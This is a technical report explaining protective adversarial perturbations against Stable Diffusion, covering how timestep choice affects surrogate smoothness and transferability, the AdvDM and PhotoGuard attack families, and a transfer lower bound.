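# Surrogate model choice and transferability in adversarial attacks on diffusion models

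## How images are perturbed against diffusion models, and where a surrogate comes in

Diffusion models are neural networks that generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, the openly released family of models that most research on this topic uses, can also redraw an existing photograph to suit a text prompt, fill in a masked region or, after some extra training on a handful of images, imitate a face or a painter's style. One technical way to counter unwanted uses of this kind is a protective perturbation, a small, bounded change that the owner makes to an image before publishing it and that spoils what a diffusion model later produces from it. Two early methods date from February 2023. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu et al., 2023) presented AdvDM, and *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj et al., 2023) presented PhotoGuard.

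Both methods borrow from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network err. The borrowed vocabulary is confusing. In their survey of the field, *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) call the image owner the defender and the person who misuses the image the attacker, even though the owner runs the adversarial attack. In this report, "attack" means the method that computes the perturbation, and "protector" means the person who runs it.

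To compute a perturbation, the protector needs gradients from a model they can run, called the surrogate. The target is the model, or the whole generation pipeline, that somebody else will later apply to the published image. Adversarial transferability is the degree to which a perturbation made on the surrogate also works on the target.

### Diffusion and latent diffusion

A diffusion model learns from images that its developers have corrupted with noise. The timestep t indexes how much noise an image carries, from 1 up to a maximum T, which is 1,000 in Stable Diffusion. In principle the noise accumulates step by step. In practice a formula in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) jumps straight to any timestep:

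x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n

Here x is the clean image and n is a sample of Gaussian noise. The coefficient ᾱ_t is a product of t factors, each slightly below 1, so it starts close to 1 and falls towards 0 as t grows. The mixture therefore changes from mostly image to almost entirely noise.

A denoising network, usually of the U-Net type, receives x_t and t and predicts the noise. With θ for the network's weights and n_θ(x_t, t) for its prediction, the noise-prediction loss is the squared error:

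L = ‖n − n_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Training lowers the average of this loss over images, timesteps and noise samples. To generate an image, the pipeline starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the predicted noise each time.

Running all this on full-size images is expensive. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved the process into a smaller latent space. An encoder E compresses the image into a latent, diffusion takes place there, and a decoder D turns the finished latent back into pixels. The noising formula changes in one place only:

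x_t = √ᾱ_t · E(x) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. A text prompt steers it by entering the denoising network at every step.

Editing slightly modifies the generation process. To make a variation of an image, the pipeline encodes the photograph, adds noise up to an intermediate timestep, and denoises from there under the user's prompt. A setting called edit strength determines how much noise is added, and therefore how much of the original remains. For inpainting, the user also supplies a mask that marks the editable region, and the pipeline keeps everything else fixed.

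### Projected gradient descent

Nearly all the attacks discussed here use the same optimiser, projected gradient descent (PGD). The protector looks for a perturbation δ that raises some loss as far as possible while no colour value changes by more than a budget ε:

maximise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε

The subscript ∞ marks the maximum norm, the largest change at any single position. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every red, green and blue value move up or down by at most 8 levels. PGD repeats one update, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) writes out in full:

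x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L) )

For each colour value, the gradient ∇L gives the direction of change that would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full step size α, regardless of the gradient's size. The projection Π then brings any value that has left the budget back within it. To lower a loss instead, the protector changes the plus to a minus.

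Liang and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps of size 1/255. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2024), which first framed surrogate choice for these models in terms of smoothness, kept the same values. Eight steps in a constant direction use up the budget, but the other 32 matter because the gradient's sign can flip at many positions during the attack.

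Other papers give the protector a larger budget. Salman and colleagues allowed 16/255 with 200 steps of 2/255, and Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, allowed 17/255 with 100 steps of 1/255. The headline results from these papers therefore reflect both the quality of the method and the size of the budget.

### Three families of attack

PGD can optimise different losses, and the choice of loss largely determines the surrogate. Chen and colleagues sort existing attacks into encoder, chain and Monte Carlo families.

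An **encoder attack** uses only E. PhotoGuard's version picks a target latent z, for example the latent of a plain grey image, and solves

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z‖² subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε

The result still looks like the original photograph to a human viewer, but its latent resembles that of the grey image. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes an editing pipeline as g(E(x)), where g is the diffusion process in latent space. Whatever g does, it therefore works from a latent that is already wrong, and the protector never has to compute a gradient through g. For comparison, Liang and colleagues tried an untargeted variant that pushes E(x + δ) as far as possible from E(x) in any direction.

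The encoder attack leaves the prompt in force. Salman and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of two men and the prompt "Two men in a wedding": the edit of the protected image has visible artefacts, but the men still wear wedding suits. Their second method, a **chain attack**, goes after the finished output instead. With f for the whole pipeline and y for a target image, the protector solves

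minimise ‖f(x + δ) − y‖² subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε

and in the same example the suits disappear. The price is memory. The gradient has to pass backwards through every application of the denoising network, and this overwhelmed a graphics processor with 40 GB. Salman and colleagues therefore differentiated through only a few steps. Chen and colleagues, on hardware of the same size, could fit at most five, whereas their editing pipelines ran with a setting of 100 denoising steps.

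A **Monte Carlo attack** raises the noise-prediction loss itself, averaged over random timesteps and noise samples:

maximise E_{t,n} ‖n − n_θ(x′_t, t)‖² subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε

where x′_t is the noised latent of x + δ. AdvDM is the standard example, and it amounts to training run backwards. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss; AdvDM holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

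Liang and colleagues derive this objective from the aim of finding an image to which the model assigns as low a probability as possible, so that the model cannot extract usable features from it. Nobody can compute that probability directly, because it is an integral over every noisy path that could end in the image. Liang and colleagues therefore replace its negative logarithm with the variational bound used in diffusion training and estimate the bound by random sampling.

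This derivation has two gaps. First, raising an upper bound on the negative log-probability does not guarantee that the negative log-probability itself rises. Second, practical training omits a weighting term from the bound, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, and AdvDM maximizes this unweighted version. The derivation therefore makes the loss reasonable to try, but the evidence for using it comes from experiments.

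The later paper *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) reports that *lowering* the same loss also gives good protection, with perturbations that look more natural. This should not work if low probability were the whole explanation.

The families can also be combined. Liang and Wu's method, Mist, adds the Monte Carlo loss, multiplied by a weight w, to an encoder loss. A large w makes Mist behave more like AdvDM, and w = 0 leaves a pure encoder attack. Their paper sets w to 10,000 by default, while Chen and colleagues, following the guidelines in Mist's code repository, use 1 and 5. Results labelled "Mist" can therefore come from rather different attacks.

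### One iteration of AdvDM

Research on timesteps mostly changes the first line of the AdvDM procedure. With the common settings, one iteration of AdvDM on a latent diffusion model runs as follows.

1. Draw a timestep t uniformly from 1 to T, and draw a noise sample n.
2. Encode the current version of the image and mix it with the noise to obtain x_t.
3. Run the denoising network once and compute the loss ‖n − n_θ(x_t, t)‖².
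4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels, going back through the network, the noising formula and the encoder.
5. Take the sign of the gradient, multiply it by 1/255 and add the result to the image.
6. Clip the image so that no colour value lies more than 8/255 from its original.

The next iteration draws a new t and n. After 40 iterations the protector has a finished image, optimized against at most 40 of the 1,000 timesteps.

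Writing out the gradient in step 4 is useful for what comes later. By the chain rule,

∇L = 2√ᾱ_t · J_Eᵀ · J_nᵀ · (n_θ(x_t, t) − n)

where J_E and J_n are the matrices of derivatives of the encoder and of the denoising network. The timestep enters in two ways. It changes how the network responds to its input, and it puts the factor √ᾱ_t in front, which shrinks as noise takes over. Step 5 then removes any such overall factor, because the sign of a number does not depend on its size. A timestep with a faint gradient therefore moves the image just as far as a timestep with a strong one. Uniform sampling gives every timestep the same say, and Chen and colleagues question exactly this when they treat the network at each timestep as a surrogate of its own.

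### Why these are transfer attacks

In image classification, a protector who holds the target's weights has no transfer problem, because the gradient comes from the same function that the perturbation is meant to fool. Researchers call this the white-box setting. Chen and colleagues argue that a protector who runs AdvDM on Stable Diffusion 1.4 does have a transfer problem, even if the editor also uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, because shared weights do not make the surrogate and target the same function.

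AdvDM's surrogate is one call to the denoising network at one timestep, and its loss is the error in the predicted noise. The target is the full pipeline, which extracts a starting latent from the image, applies the denoising network at a sequence of timesteps, each working on the output of the last, and decodes the result. The protector wants to make the finished picture less realistic, but the attack never computes that picture. A large error in a single prediction might disappear or grow over the remaining steps, and the AdvDM objective does not distinguish the two cases.

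The protector also cannot see the editor's choices, including the prompt, the mask, the edit strength, the random seed and the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt influences each denoising step. Each combination defines a slightly different function of the image, so one published photograph must be protected against many functions even if every editor uses the same weights. A chain attack comes closer to the editor's computation because it simulates the pipeline, but it must assume a particular prompt and mask, and it covers only a few of the steps.

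Experiments tend to remove some of this uncertainty. Salman and colleagues first searched for a seed that gave a realistic edit of the clean image, then used the same seed on the protected one. This is good practice because any difference between the two edits must then come from the perturbation, but protectors won't get such a clean comparison in real use.

The gap widens further when the target model's weights differ from the surrogate's. Liang and colleagues tested AdvDM on scenario.gg, a commercial service with closed models, and found chaotic textures in the output, though weaker ones than in their white-box tests. They give only example images for this test, with no measurements. According to *MIRAGE*, users can now access most powerful editing models only through an API, so the protector gets no gradients and has to use a surrogate.

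The surrogate may also differ from the target model because a published image can be fed to models that did not exist when it was perturbed. Salman and colleagues doubt that any perturbation transfers perfectly, and they propose a policy under which developers would offer the protection themselves and train future models to respond to the old perturbations.

"Transfer" is arguably a loose term here. In classification, the surrogate and the target perform the same task, and the protector attacks the same kind of loss on both. With diffusion models, a single noise prediction and a finished edit are different kinds of output. The term is still useful because it connects this setting to existing theory about which surrogates transfer well. Whether that theory holds here has to be settled by checking its assumptions and by experiment.

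### Editing targets and fine-tuning targets

So far the target has been a pipeline with fixed weights that takes the perturbed image as its input. Image variation and inpainting are both editing targets of this kind. A fine-tuning target first trains on the image, usually along with a few others, and then generates.

Three fine-tuning techniques recur in the literature. Textual inversion keeps the model's weights fixed and optimises a single new "word", a vector that represents the object or style in the training images. Liang and colleagues trained each word on five images for 5,000 optimisation steps. Textual inversion still counts as fine-tuning because the perturbed image affects the output through an optimisation. DreamBooth changes the weights of the diffusion model itself, while LoRA freezes them and trains small layers inserted into the model.

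Peng and colleagues instead divide the field by whether the pipeline takes an image as input at generation time. The two divisions mostly agree, but style transfer can fall on either side. A forger may learn a painter's style by textual inversion and then apply it to an unrelated photograph. The photograph is the input at generation time. The perturbed paintings are used earlier, as training data, so the painter who perturbed them is targeting fine-tuning.

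The mismatch between surrogate and target differs between editing and fine-tuning. Against an editing target, AdvDM optimises a loss that the pipeline never computes. Against a fine-tuning target, it optimises much the same loss that the imitator will use for training, but the imitator then spends thousands of steps reducing that loss on the perturbed images. The perturbation works as what Chen and colleagues call poisoned data, and can do damage only through what the model learns. If fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, the model gradually stops resembling the surrogate that the protector attacked. Anti-DreamBooth, a method aimed at DreamBooth, addresses this by alternately updating the perturbation and the surrogate's weights.

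### Measuring disruption

Almost every study reports the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID measures the distance between two sets of images, using the mean and covariance of the features that a pretrained recognition network extracts from each set. It is normally used to rate image generators, where lower is better. A protector wants a higher FID, because it means that the outputs have moved further from what the imitator or editor wanted.

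Liang and colleagues tested different perturbation budgets on photographs of aeroplanes, running textual inversion on the perturbed photographs and comparing the generated images with the originals. The FID was 54.0 without an attack and 54.5 with a budget of 2/255. It then climbed steeply before flattening, reaching 116.8 at 4/255, 186.1 at 8/255, 217.1 at 16/255 and 240.3 at 32/255. Going from 40 iterations to 1,000 raised the FID from 186.1 to 211.9, but also raised the computing time per image from about 6 seconds to 167. A version of the attack without repeated sampling of timesteps and noise reached 164.4, so the Monte Carlo sampling contributes something, though less than the budget does.

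FID results also show that the type of target matters. With the Monte Carlo loss alone, Liang and Wu raised the FID of imitated Van Gogh paintings from 237.6 to 465.8 under textual inversion, but only from 274.4 to 376.2 under DreamBooth, where the model's weights change. They generated just 50 images per fine-tuned model, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the difference between the two increases is harder to dismiss.

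Values from different papers can't be compared directly, because each paper uses different sets of images. Chen and colleagues compare the edited images with the originals. An edit is supposed to differ from its original, so even unprotected images score 164.3 in their image-variation test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and only the increase over that baseline counts as disruption. Salman and colleagues compare edits of protected images with edits of unprotected ones. In their test, random noise of the same strength scored 82.6, even though they found it ineffective as protection.

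The other common measures each take a line:

- Precision is the share of generated images that resemble the real ones.
- The Inception Score rewards output that is recognisable and varied.
- CLIP similarity rates how well an image matches its prompt.
- CLIP-IQA, BRISQUE and LIQE rate visual quality without a reference image.
- PSNR, SSIM, VIFp and FSIM compare two images for pixel-level or structural similarity.
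- LPIPS and CIEDE2000 serve mainly to check how visible the perturbation itself is.

These measures can contradict each other. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (Ye, Chen and Wang, 2025) compared eight protection methods on DreamBooth models of people's faces. AdvDM raised the FID from 199.9 to 344.2, which indicates strong disruption, but it also lowered the BRISQUE score from 9.8 to 3.2, which by that measure indicates better image quality.

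## Each timestep as a separate surrogate, and how smoothness varies between them

The original AdvDM samples the timestep t at random only to estimate an average. Chen and colleagues instead treat t as part of the denoising network's weights, so each fixed t gives a separate, complete model. One copy of Stable Diffusion then supplies 1,000 surrogates, and sampling t selects among them. If some of these surrogates transfer better than others, a protector can improve the attack by sampling t from a narrower range.

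### One network as 1,000 surrogates

Each timestep can be treated fairly literally as a separate surrogate because of how the denoising network uses t. The network receives t as a vector, which it processes and adds to the activations inside its layers. Once the protector fixes t, the added numbers are constant and act like bias terms, which are part of a network's weights.

With the encoder and the noising step included, the surrogate for timestep t is the function

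n_θ∪t(x) = n_θ(√ᾱ_t · E(x) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n, t)

where the subscript θ∪t stands for "the weights together with the timestep". The function takes an image and returns a noise prediction. Two surrogates with different t therefore differ in their bias-like constants and also in how much of the image reaches the network.

The noise sample n is both part of the input and the correct answer with which the loss compares the prediction. In their theory, Chen and colleagues put n where a classifier's loss has the label. A classifier never receives its label as input, so the analogy with image classification is slightly loose.

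They write SM with a lower limit a and an upper limit b for the set of surrogates at timesteps a < t ≤ b. They divide the range into ten folds of 100 timesteps and name each attack after its fold. AdvDM 800–900 draws t uniformly from 801 to 900, and ordinary AdvDM is AdvDM 0–1000. Mist 800–900 restricts the Monte Carlo part of Mist in the same way and leaves its encoder loss unchanged. The smallest possible set contains a single surrogate, as in AdvDM 999–1000, which always uses t = 1,000.

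The rest of the procedure stays the same, and each iteration takes no more compute than before. Over 40 iterations, ordinary AdvDM takes on average only four steps at timesteps between 801 and 900. AdvDM 800–900 takes all 40 steps in that range, at about 33 different timesteps.

In image classification, a protector who wants another surrogate has to train or download another network. A diffusion model already provides one at each timestep, but these surrogates share all their trained weights, and neighbouring timesteps give almost the same function. They therefore vary much less than 1,000 separately trained networks would. Treating each timestep as a separate surrogate is useful only if some property that affects transfer changes with t, and the property Chen and colleagues examine is smoothness.

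### What smoothness means

A model is β-smooth if, for any two images x₁ and x₂ and any label y,

‖∇L(x₁, y) − ∇L(x₂, y)‖ ≤ β · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The number β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the image changes. A smaller β means a smoother model, and at β = 0 the gradient never changes, so the loss is linear in the image. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of image classifiers that resist transferred attacks, uses the same definition. It is one of the two works from which Chen and colleagues adapt their theory.

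Smoothness matters for PGD because PGD follows gradients. If β is small, the gradient at the original photograph remains a good approximation of the gradient throughout the perturbation budget. If β is large, the direction that increases the loss can change within a few steps, and the finished perturbation may depend on small-scale features of the surrogate's loss that the target doesn't share. This is only an intuition, which a formal bound on transferability makes more precise under further assumptions.

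For a loss with continuous second derivatives, the smallest valid β is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, over all images and labels. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 values, so its Hessian has about 618 billion entries and would take up roughly 2.5 terabytes at four bytes each. Chen and colleagues considered measuring the Hessian's dominant eigenvalue, but it required too much computation even with an A100 graphics processor, so they measured the gradient norm instead.

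### What the gradient norms show

For each timestep, Chen and colleagues averaged the length of the loss gradient over images and noise samples. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, this average falls as t grows, with little change at small t. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it is also lowest at large t, but it stays much higher than on the two older models.

They call the plotted norm "smoothness" and write that it decreases as t increases. This is easy to read backwards, because a lower norm means a smoother model, as their caption explains. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 thus become smoother as t grows, while 2.1 is relatively sharp throughout.

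They predicted from these curves that perturbations made at large t would transfer better than those made at small t on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and that Monte Carlo perturbations would be relatively weak on 2.1 whichever timesteps the protector uses. Their image-editing experiments largely agree with both predictions.

Comparing timesteps of one model involves far fewer confounding differences than comparing models. Stability AI fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 from Stable Diffusion 2, according to the checkpoint's description page, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*. Stable Diffusion 2 models use a different text encoder from versions 1.4 and 1.5, and the 2.1 checkpoint targets 768 × 768 pixel images, while the test images are 512 × 512. A weak result on 2.1 is therefore consistent with the smoothness explanation, but it doesn't show that smoothness is the cause.

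### How the noise schedule shrinks the gradient

The gradient norm falls partly because the chain rule multiplies the gradient by √ᾱ_t. If everything else stayed the same across timesteps, the norm would shrink in proportion to this factor.

The noise schedule determines how large this effect is. Let b_k be the variance of the noise that step k adds. In Stable Diffusion, √b_k rises linearly from √0.00085 at the first step to √0.012 at the thousandth, and ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − b_k) over the first t steps. This gives the following values.

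| Timestep t | Image factor √ᾱ_t | Noise factor √(1 − ᾱ_t) | Squared image factor ᾱ_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 900 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.005 |

The image factor at t = 900 is about an eighth of its value at t = 100. It also falls slowly at first, which fits the small early decline in the measured norms. But the gap between models must come from the networks rather than this factor, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses the same schedule as 1.4 and 1.5.

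Smoothness depends on second derivatives, and most of these shrink faster. Differentiating the loss a second time gives a Hessian of the form

H = ᾱ_t · J_Eᵀ A J_E + √ᾱ_t · B

Here J_E is again the encoder's matrix of derivatives, A contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the noisy latent, and B comes from the curvature of the encoder itself. The curvature through the denoiser is multiplied by the square of the image factor because the noising formula scales down any change in the encoded image before it reaches the network, and the chain rule then scales down the resulting change in the gradient. If A and B stayed constant, going from t = 100 to t = 900 would shrink the denoiser's contribution about 63-fold and the encoder's about 8-fold.

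A and B do not in fact stay constant, because the denoiser's own derivatives also change with t. One way to see this is to convert the noise prediction into an estimate of the clean latent. Call the estimate ẑ, and define it as the latent that would give the observed x_t if the predicted noise were correct:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · ẑ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n_θ(x_t, t)

Subtracting the true noising formula from this equation shows that the noise-prediction loss is a weighted error in the estimated latent:

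L = ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) · ‖E(x) − ẑ‖²

The weight in front falls from 8.6 at t = 100 to 0.38 at t = 500 and 0.015 at t = 900, which pushes the gradient down as t grows. The weight is large at small t because the noise is faint there, so a small error in the image estimate becomes a large error in the noise estimate.

Another effect works in the opposite direction. At small t the network receives an almost clean latent, so when the protector changes the image, ẑ largely follows E(x) and the difference between them hardly changes. At large t the noise hides most of the image, so ẑ follows E(x) much less closely and the difference changes more. The algebra doesn't determine which effect is stronger, but in measurements on 1.4 and 1.5 the gradient norm falls overall as t increases.

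The steepness of the measured decline also depends on how the loss is defined. Chen and colleagues use the length of the noise error, ‖n − n_θ‖, in their theory, while AdvDM maximizes its square. For one timestep and one noise sample, both gradients point in the same direction, so a sign-based attack takes the same step with either loss. However, squaring multiplies the gradient's norm by twice the length of the error. Because that error tends to be smaller at large t, the squared loss would give a steeper curve.

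### How well the gradient norm stands in for smoothness

Smoothness depends on how quickly the gradient changes, not on how large it is, so ranking losses by gradient norm can put them in the wrong order. With a single input value x, the loss 50x has a gradient of 50 everywhere, so β = 0 and the loss is perfectly smooth. The loss sin(100x)/100 has a gradient that never exceeds 1 in size, but this gradient swings between −1 and 1 so fast that β = 100.

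Chen and colleagues justify using the gradient norm by citing *TRS* for the claim that it bounds smoothness. The claim in *TRS* is about training. For common neural networks, limiting the gradient norm can also limit β, intuitively because penalising large gradients keeps the weights small, and a network with small weights cannot bend very sharply. This intuition doesn't carry over to timesteps, because all 1,000 surrogates share the same trained weights. The chain rule gives a better argument within one model, since the same image factor appears in both the gradient and the curvature.

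Experiments also suggest that gradient norms at isolated points are an incomplete measure of smoothness. *TRS* compares two ways of training an ensemble, a group of classifiers that predict together. Both penalise similarity between the classifiers' gradients as well as the gradient norm. One penalises the norm only at the training images, while the other searches near each training image for the point with the largest norm and penalises it there.

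The researchers then attacked both ensembles on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 50 steps of PGD. With a budget of 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the ensemble with the pointwise penalty classified 73.4% of the attacked images correctly, against 93.0% for the ensemble with the neighbourhood penalty. With a budget of 0.15, the figures were 30.2% and 85.1%. Accuracy under attack does not directly measure β, and the neighbourhood penalty still uses gradient norms. But the results suggest that a small gradient at an image is a poor guide to the gradients a short distance away.

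Chen and colleagues plot average norms, whereas β is a worst case over all pairs of images. These norms also describe the model at individual images, while PGD moves away from the original image and can spend many iterations near the edge of the budget, so the attack depends on how the gradient changes along that path.

β also depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying a loss by 10 multiplies both its gradient norm and its β by 10, but PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so the perturbation would be the same. A β that is low only because the loss is smaller therefore doesn't help the protector. Curvature relative to the gradient, roughly β divided by the gradient norm, is more relevant because it indicates how far PGD can move before the gradient's direction changes substantially. After this division, the denoiser's contribution to the Hessian above keeps one factor of √ᾱ_t, which favours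 large t, while the encoder's contribution keeps none. A plot of gradient norms alone can't show how this ratio behaves.

A direct check of smoothness would be computationally feasible. The protector could compute the gradient at an image and at a slightly perturbed copy, using the same timestep and noise sample, and divide the change in the gradient by the size of the perturbation. By definition, β is at least as large as any such ratio. Each ratio requires two gradient computations, not the full Hessian. The protector could also estimate the Hessian's largest eigenvalue from repeated Hessian-vector products, which takes more computation but does not require storing the matrix. Chen and colleagues report neither measurement, so the claim that smoothness itself improves with t rests on the proxy and on partial support from the chain rule.

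### When noise swamps the perturbation

The shrinking image factor also shrinks the protector's change to the latent, which is a disadvantage. The factor on the image is about three times the factor on the noise at t = 100, but only about an eighth of it at t = 900. A surrogate may be smooth at large t partly because the image, including the perturbation, barely affects its output.

Lei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner*, found that this disadvantage can dominate. Their attack, ScorePGD, mainly targets image classifiers. Its surrogate is a classifier trained on noisy images to guide a diffusion model. Like the denoising network, this classifier takes t as an input, so choosing a timestep again means choosing a surrogate. At each iteration, ScorePGD adds fresh noise to the image at a fixed timestep and changes the image to lower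 the probability that the surrogate assigns to the correct label.

ScorePGD fooled classifiers more often at smaller timesteps. Its success rate against ResNet50, a standard image classifier, was 66.4% at t = 20, 64.6% at t = 40 and 62.0% at t = 60. The rate also fell with each increase in t for the other four classifiers tested. It fell most for the largest, a wide residual network, from 62.1% to 55.3%. The trend was slightly less regular when a diffusion model cleaned the images before classification. Against ResNet50, the attack then succeeded marginally more often at t = 40 than at t = 20, and least often at t = 60.

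Lei and colleagues attribute the decline to the noise overwhelming the perturbation. They add that at large t the loss does not change during the PGD iterations. However, they give no success rates above t = 60, which is near the beginning of the range, so we can infer little about how fast the attack weakens later.

The result may still be consistent with the preference for large t in diffusion models, because both attacks use only the sign of the gradient. A faint gradient becomes a problem if noise makes its sign unreliable, so that successive steps cancel.

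A rough calculation shows how reliable the signs must be for each attack. Suppose the sign at some colour value is right with probability p at each iteration, independently of the other iterations. Ignoring the budget's limits, 40 iterations then move that value an average of 40 × (2p − 1) steps in the right direction. The budgets of AdvDM and ScorePGD are both eight steps wide. For AdvDM, p = 0.6 is enough to reach the edge, but Lei and colleagues ran ScorePGD for only 10 iterations, which would require p = 0.9. Noisy signs should therefore hurt ScorePGD considerably more.

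The two losses also behave differently when noise hides the image. A classifier given almost pure noise can do little better than guess from how common each class is. Its output hardly depends on the image, so its loss goes flat, as Lei and colleagues observed. The noise-prediction loss retains more information because it compares the prediction with the noise that was added. In the formula with ẑ, the clean latent E(x) still appears explicitly at every t.

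At very large t, an ideal denoiser's ẑ would approach an average latent for the prompt, whatever the noise sample. The gradient would then push E(x) away from that average in nearly the same direction at every iteration. Stable Diffusion only approximates this limit, because some of the image's coarse layout survives even at t = 900.

A measurement on Stable Diffusion 1.4 supports this account. Chen and colleagues computed the average cosine similarity between gradients at different timesteps, with separate noise samples for each, and found that gradients at neighbouring timesteps agree more closely as t grows. If noise made the gradient directions random at large t, this agreement should fall. Greater agreement might also help the attack for reasons unrelated to smoothness, so experiments on restricted timesteps have to rule out that explanation.

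Small t may also suit ScorePGD for a simpler reason. ResNet50 classifies images without added noise, so its task is closer to that of a surrogate working on nearly clean images than to that of one working on very noisy images. This similarity does not explain why large t works better in editing. In Chen and colleagues' image-variation tests with Stable Diffusion, an edit strength of 0.7 started denoising near t = 700, yet the strongest perturbations from version 1.4 came from timesteps above 800, which the editing pipeline never used.

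## Why a smoother surrogate can transfer better: the lower bound and its limits

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the best perturbations against image editing came from timesteps that the editing pipeline never ran. Chen and colleagues explain this with a general theorem that gives a lower bound on the probability that a perturbation which works on the surrogate also works on the target. The bound rises as the surrogate becomes smoother. It also depends on how similar the two models' gradients are, how often the perturbation succeeds on the surrogate, and how easily the target breaks. For many values of these quantities, the bound provides no guarantee because it is negative.

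### From wrong labels to high losses

The theorem began as a result about image classifiers. In *TRS*, an attack transfers at a given image if the surrogate F and the target G both label the clean image correctly and both mislabel the perturbed one. The paper bounds the probability of this event in terms of smoothness and gradient similarity. With L_F and L_G for the two models' losses, the gradient similarity at an image x is

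s(x) = ∇L_F(x) · ∇L_G(x) / (‖∇L_F(x)‖ · ‖∇L_G(x)‖)

The quantity s(x) is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. At 1 they point the same way, at 0 they are perpendicular, and at −1 they point in opposite directions, so a small step that raises one loss fastest lowers the other fastest. The lower bound uses the worst case, S, the smallest value of s(x) over all images and labels.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, adapted the bound to study why training a classifier on slightly perturbed images makes it a better surrogate, while training it on strongly perturbed images does not. The β in *TRS* is a worst case over the whole input space, including unrealistic images. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the largest dominant eigenvalue of the Hessian over the data distribution. This local value never exceeds β, so it gives a tighter bound. They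 also gave each model its own value, which suits a protector who can choose the surrogate but not the target.

The tighter bound also assumes that the loss curves no more sharply at perturbed images than at ordinary ones. This assumption is needed because the proof must bound the curvature along the whole path from x to x + δ, and the perturbed images on that path may lie outside the data distribution.

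Chen and colleagues went back to a global β and changed what counts as success. An image generator's output has no correct label, so they count a perturbation as successful when it pushes the model's loss above a fixed threshold, L₁ for the surrogate and L₂ for the target. The surrogate's loss is the length of the noise error at one timestep. The target's loss is D(f(x), x_ori), where f is the editing pipeline, x_ori is the image to protect, and D is any differentiable measure of how bad the output is.

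In classification, the threshold is the lowest loss among the wrong labels, which the loss for the correct label has to exceed, whereas L₁ and L₂ can be chosen freely. D also scores one image at a time, but FID, the main measure in the experiments, compares sets of images. The experimental results can therefore match or contradict the trend that the theorem predicts, but they do not test the bound itself.

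### Theorem 3.7

Suppose that both models are β-smooth and that every perturbation δ is shorter than ε in ordinary Euclidean length. Theorem 3.7 of Chen and colleagues then gives

P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (γ_F + γ_G) − [ε(1 + α) − c_F(1 − α)] / (ε − c_G) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − c_G)] · √(2 − 2S)

An attack transfers when both losses are at or below their thresholds on the clean image and above them on the perturbed image. The probabilities are taken over images, and the other terms are defined below.

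- α is the failure rate on the surrogate. The perturbed image pushes the surrogate's loss above L₁ with probability at least 1 − α.
- γ_F and γ_G are the two risks, the probabilities that a clean image already exceeds L₁ on the surrogate or L₂ on the target.
- c_F is the smallest value, over all images, of (L₁ − L_F(x) − βε²/2) / ‖∇L_F(x)‖.
- c_G is the largest value, over all images, of (L₂ − L_G(x) + βε²/2) / ‖∇L_G(x)‖.
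- S is the worst-case gradient similarity.

For diffusion models, S is a minimum over more cases than for classifiers. Two classifiers use the same label for an image, but here the surrogate's "label" is a noise sample and the target's is the original image. S is therefore the minimum over every combination of image, noise sample and reference image.

The protector's attacks limit the largest change at any position. Chen and colleagues convert this limit to a Euclidean one by multiplying it by √N, where N is the number of colour values. For a 512 × 512 image, √N is about 887, so a budget of 8/255 becomes a Euclidean budget of about 27.8 when colour values run from 0 to 1. The curvature term βε²/2 is then about 387β, so even a small β can make a large difference.

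### How the proof works

A transfer can fail in four ways. The clean image may already exceed L₁ on the surrogate (with probability at most γ_F) or L₂ on the target (at most γ_G), or the perturbed image may fail to exceed L₁ on the surrogate (at most α) or L₂ on the target. The rest of the proof bounds the probability of this last failure.

It starts with a Taylor expansion, which splits the change in the surrogate's loss into a part from the slope and a part from the curvature:

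L_F(x + δ) ≤ L_F(x) + δ · ∇L_F(x) + βε²/2

Dividing the slope term by the length of the gradient gives the distance that δ moves the image in the gradient's direction. Call this distance the perturbation's reach on the surrogate. If δ pushes the loss above L₁, rearranging the inequality shows that its reach is greater than

(L₁ − L_F(x) − βε²/2) / ‖∇L_F(x)‖

which is never smaller than c_F. Breaking the surrogate therefore takes a reach of more than c_F at every image.

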